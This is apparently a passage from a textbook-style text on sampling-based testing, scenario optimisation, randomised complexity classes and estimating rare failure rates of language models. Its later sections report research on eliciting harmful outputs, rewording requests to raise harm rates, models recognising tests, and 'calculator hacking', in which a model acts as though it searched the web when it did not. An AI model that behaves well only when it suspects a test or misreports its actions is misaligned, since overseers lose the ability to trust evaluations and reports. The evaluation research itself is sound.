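An AI system could supply the rotas. If it finds a working rota for each of the 3,000 sets, the rotas are witnesses, and the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of sets have no rota. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the tester checks every rota.

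Suppose instead that the AI finds no rota for 60 of the 3,000 sets, so its failure rate is about 2%. The share of sets that have no rota could be anywhere from zero to about 2%, since the AI may have missed or withheld some rotas. A better AI might lower the failure rate to 1% without any change at the hospital. To show that the hospital is short of nurses, someone must prove that no rota exists for a particular set of absences.

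The critic has to show that no rota works for a given set of absences, and trying random rotas does not show this. If a million random rotas all fail for those absences, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three rotas in a million work.

### Designing against sampled scenarios

In an ∃∀ problem, sampling can help choose the design as well as test it. Suppose the workshop must decide how much to make of ten products before it knows how much machine time each will need. A perfectly safe plan would stay within the limits for every possible combination of machine times. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) explains the *scenario approach*, in which the planner draws random scenarios and chooses the best plan that works in all of them. If the limits are linear in the plan, this is an ordinary linear program with many limits.

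Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced the method in 2005, and Campi and Simone Garatti published a sharp bound in 2008. Let V be the probability that the chosen plan fails in a new scenario. With N sampled scenarios and d adjustable numbers in the plan, the probability that V exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to i = d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N.

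For d = 1 the bound is (1 − ε)^N, as for clean trials. For example, an engineer might build a tank just large enough for the heaviest of N randomly sampled storms. The tank is too small for more than a fraction ε of storms only if none of the N samples was among the heaviest ε. The workshop's plan has d = 10, so the planner needs about 15,700 scenarios to be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.1% of scenarios. The number is higher than 3,000 because the planner uses the same scenarios to choose the plan and to test it.

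The bound depends on convexity. In a convex problem, at most d of the scenarios determine the best plan, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The sampled problem can therefore produce a bad plan only if, by chance, none of the other scenarios exposes its weaknesses. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states the usual assumptions: the constraints are convex in the plan for each fixed scenario, and the sampled problem always has exactly one best plan. The constraints may depend on the scenario in any way.

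Programs for making rotas do not form a convex set. A program could store a working rota for each sampled set of absences and print a blank page for all others. It would pass every sampled scenario but fail almost all others. If the designer chooses from a list of M programs, the chance that at least one program with a failure rate above ε passes n trials is at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ, so ln(M/δ)/ε trials are enough to keep that chance to at most δ. For programs of 1,000 bits, M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the designer needs about 696,000 trials. Testing the finished program on fresh samples takes only 3,000 trials.

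### When chance replaces the opponent

Sampling replaces "for every x" with "for most x", which one can treat as a new kind of quantifier. A single random quantifier adds little power. BPP, the class for randomised algorithms, lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the formula from Clemens Lautemann's proof. Let A(x, r) mean that the algorithm accepts input x with random bits r. If r has m bits, the answer for x is yes exactly when

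∃z₁ … z_m ∀y: A(x, z₁ ⊕ y) or … or A(x, z_m ⊕ y),

where zᵢ ⊕ y is y with its bits flipped wherever zᵢ has a 1.

Suppose m is 100 and the algorithm errs with probability at most one in a million. If the answer is no, each zᵢ makes the algorithm accept for at most a millionth of all y. The 100 strings together make it accept for at most 0.01% of all y, so no choice of the zᵢ works for every y. If the answer is yes, the chance that 100 randomly chosen zᵢ all fail for a given y is at most 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Since there are only about 10³⁰ possible y, some choice of the zᵢ works for every y.

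In 1985, Christos Papadimitriou gave the name "games against nature" to contests that alternate random and existential moves. White still chooses the ∃ variables of a formula, but coin tosses set the others. In the formula from the section on alternating machines, White is certain to win by setting a = 1. With a = 0, White loses to a skilled Black but wins half the time when coin tosses replace Black.

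Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether White can win with probability above ½ is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE by the same averaging tree walk used for interactive proofs. Even telling a certain win from an almost certain loss is PSPACE-hard. In the interactive proof for quantified formulas, the verifier sends only random challenges, so the prover is playing a game against nature, which it wins with certainty if the claim is true and almost never if it is false. The hardness of this rougher problem comes from letting the number of rounds grow, since any fixed number reduces to the Arthur–Merlin form, which lies in Π₂.

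If each morning's absences are random, the hospital can test a fixed policy by simulating 3,000 runs of d days each. Deciding whether there is a policy that would cope 99% of the time means solving a game against nature, and simulating one policy does not do that.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers of language models often want to know about failures far rarer than one in 3,000. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to compare secret passwords without leaking anything through the time the comparison takes. Neither the original model nor the retrained one typically failed in 2,000 runs, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

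*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. If an altered model gives a certain harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, and could then estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They also showed why a single answer per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully when it always picked its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

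One can apply the same correction to the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster in certain kinds of questions. By sampling those questions more often, it estimated failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative error of about 1%.

Reichherzer and colleagues partly rely on extrapolation. Their method shifts the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction from safety training until failures are common, measures the failure rate, and extends the trend back to the unshifted model. With about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan, it estimated failure rates as low as about 10⁻⁵. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires access to word probabilities from the model before and after safety training, and it assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range.

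Another kind of extrapolation goes from a few requests to many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that −ln p for the riskiest request tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has p = e^(−20), about one in 500 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = e^(−10), about one in 22,000. Since −ln p has halved, the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 is e^(−5), or 0.7%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is e^(−2.5), or 8%. A developer can therefore forecast failures before any test has produced one.

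Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Deployments can be many thousands of times larger than that, and the experiments did not go beyond a thousandfold increase.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied still smaller probabilities, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, in models with one to four layers. The unwanted event was the model choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on random input. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while the true values came from about 4.3 billion runs. One method looked for inputs that cause the event and used importance sampling. Another split the model's internal activations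 into two parts, treated them as independent, and recombined them into 65,536² artificial samples. Importance sampling was more accurate overall.

The second approach is still interesting for flaws without usable witnesses. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the bits as random lets us estimate that output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, argues for developing such methods, which could detect dangers that no search for bad inputs would find. These methods depend on an assumption of independence, and an error in that assumption can make the estimate useless.

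*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a third method on the same problem. The method breaks a rare event into stages and moves through the model's activations from one stage to the next. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each, for example, give 10⁻⁶. This method often had the smallest errors when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method of artificial samples could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

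### Does real use resemble the test?

All these estimates depend on the distribution sampled. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often artificial prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive text. The results varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

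A small mismatch between testing and use does limited harm. If no input is more than 100 times as common in use as in testing, a failure rate of 0.1% in the test means at most 10% in use. But no such limit exists if the test leaves out some kind of input that occurs in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a kind of prompt so rare that a million test prompts would probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. When a test misses such prompts, forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues tend to be too low.

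OpenAI has tested how well past conversations can predict a new model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with earlier models, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, and less to changes in what users asked. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the same rates as the previous model,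 but they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. They also note that a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Adaptive users pose a harder problem, because they choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds. The adversaries that beat KataGo did not play like typical opponents. Small changes can also expose a weak spot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about spreading xenophobia 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% for the most effective wording. A user who finds such a wording can repeat it and share it, so its frequency in earlier conversations is a poor predictor of its frequency next week. The experiments by Jones and colleagues covered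 only adversaries who do not adapt.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated deployments as tests about as often as real conversations. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on this, but if it behaves well only when it suspects a test, thousands of clean trials are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

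Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe without waiting for one to occur. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident on a meaningless input. Their experiments covered only single tokens and inputs with independent tokens, not the long plans and conversations in which such behaviour would matter.
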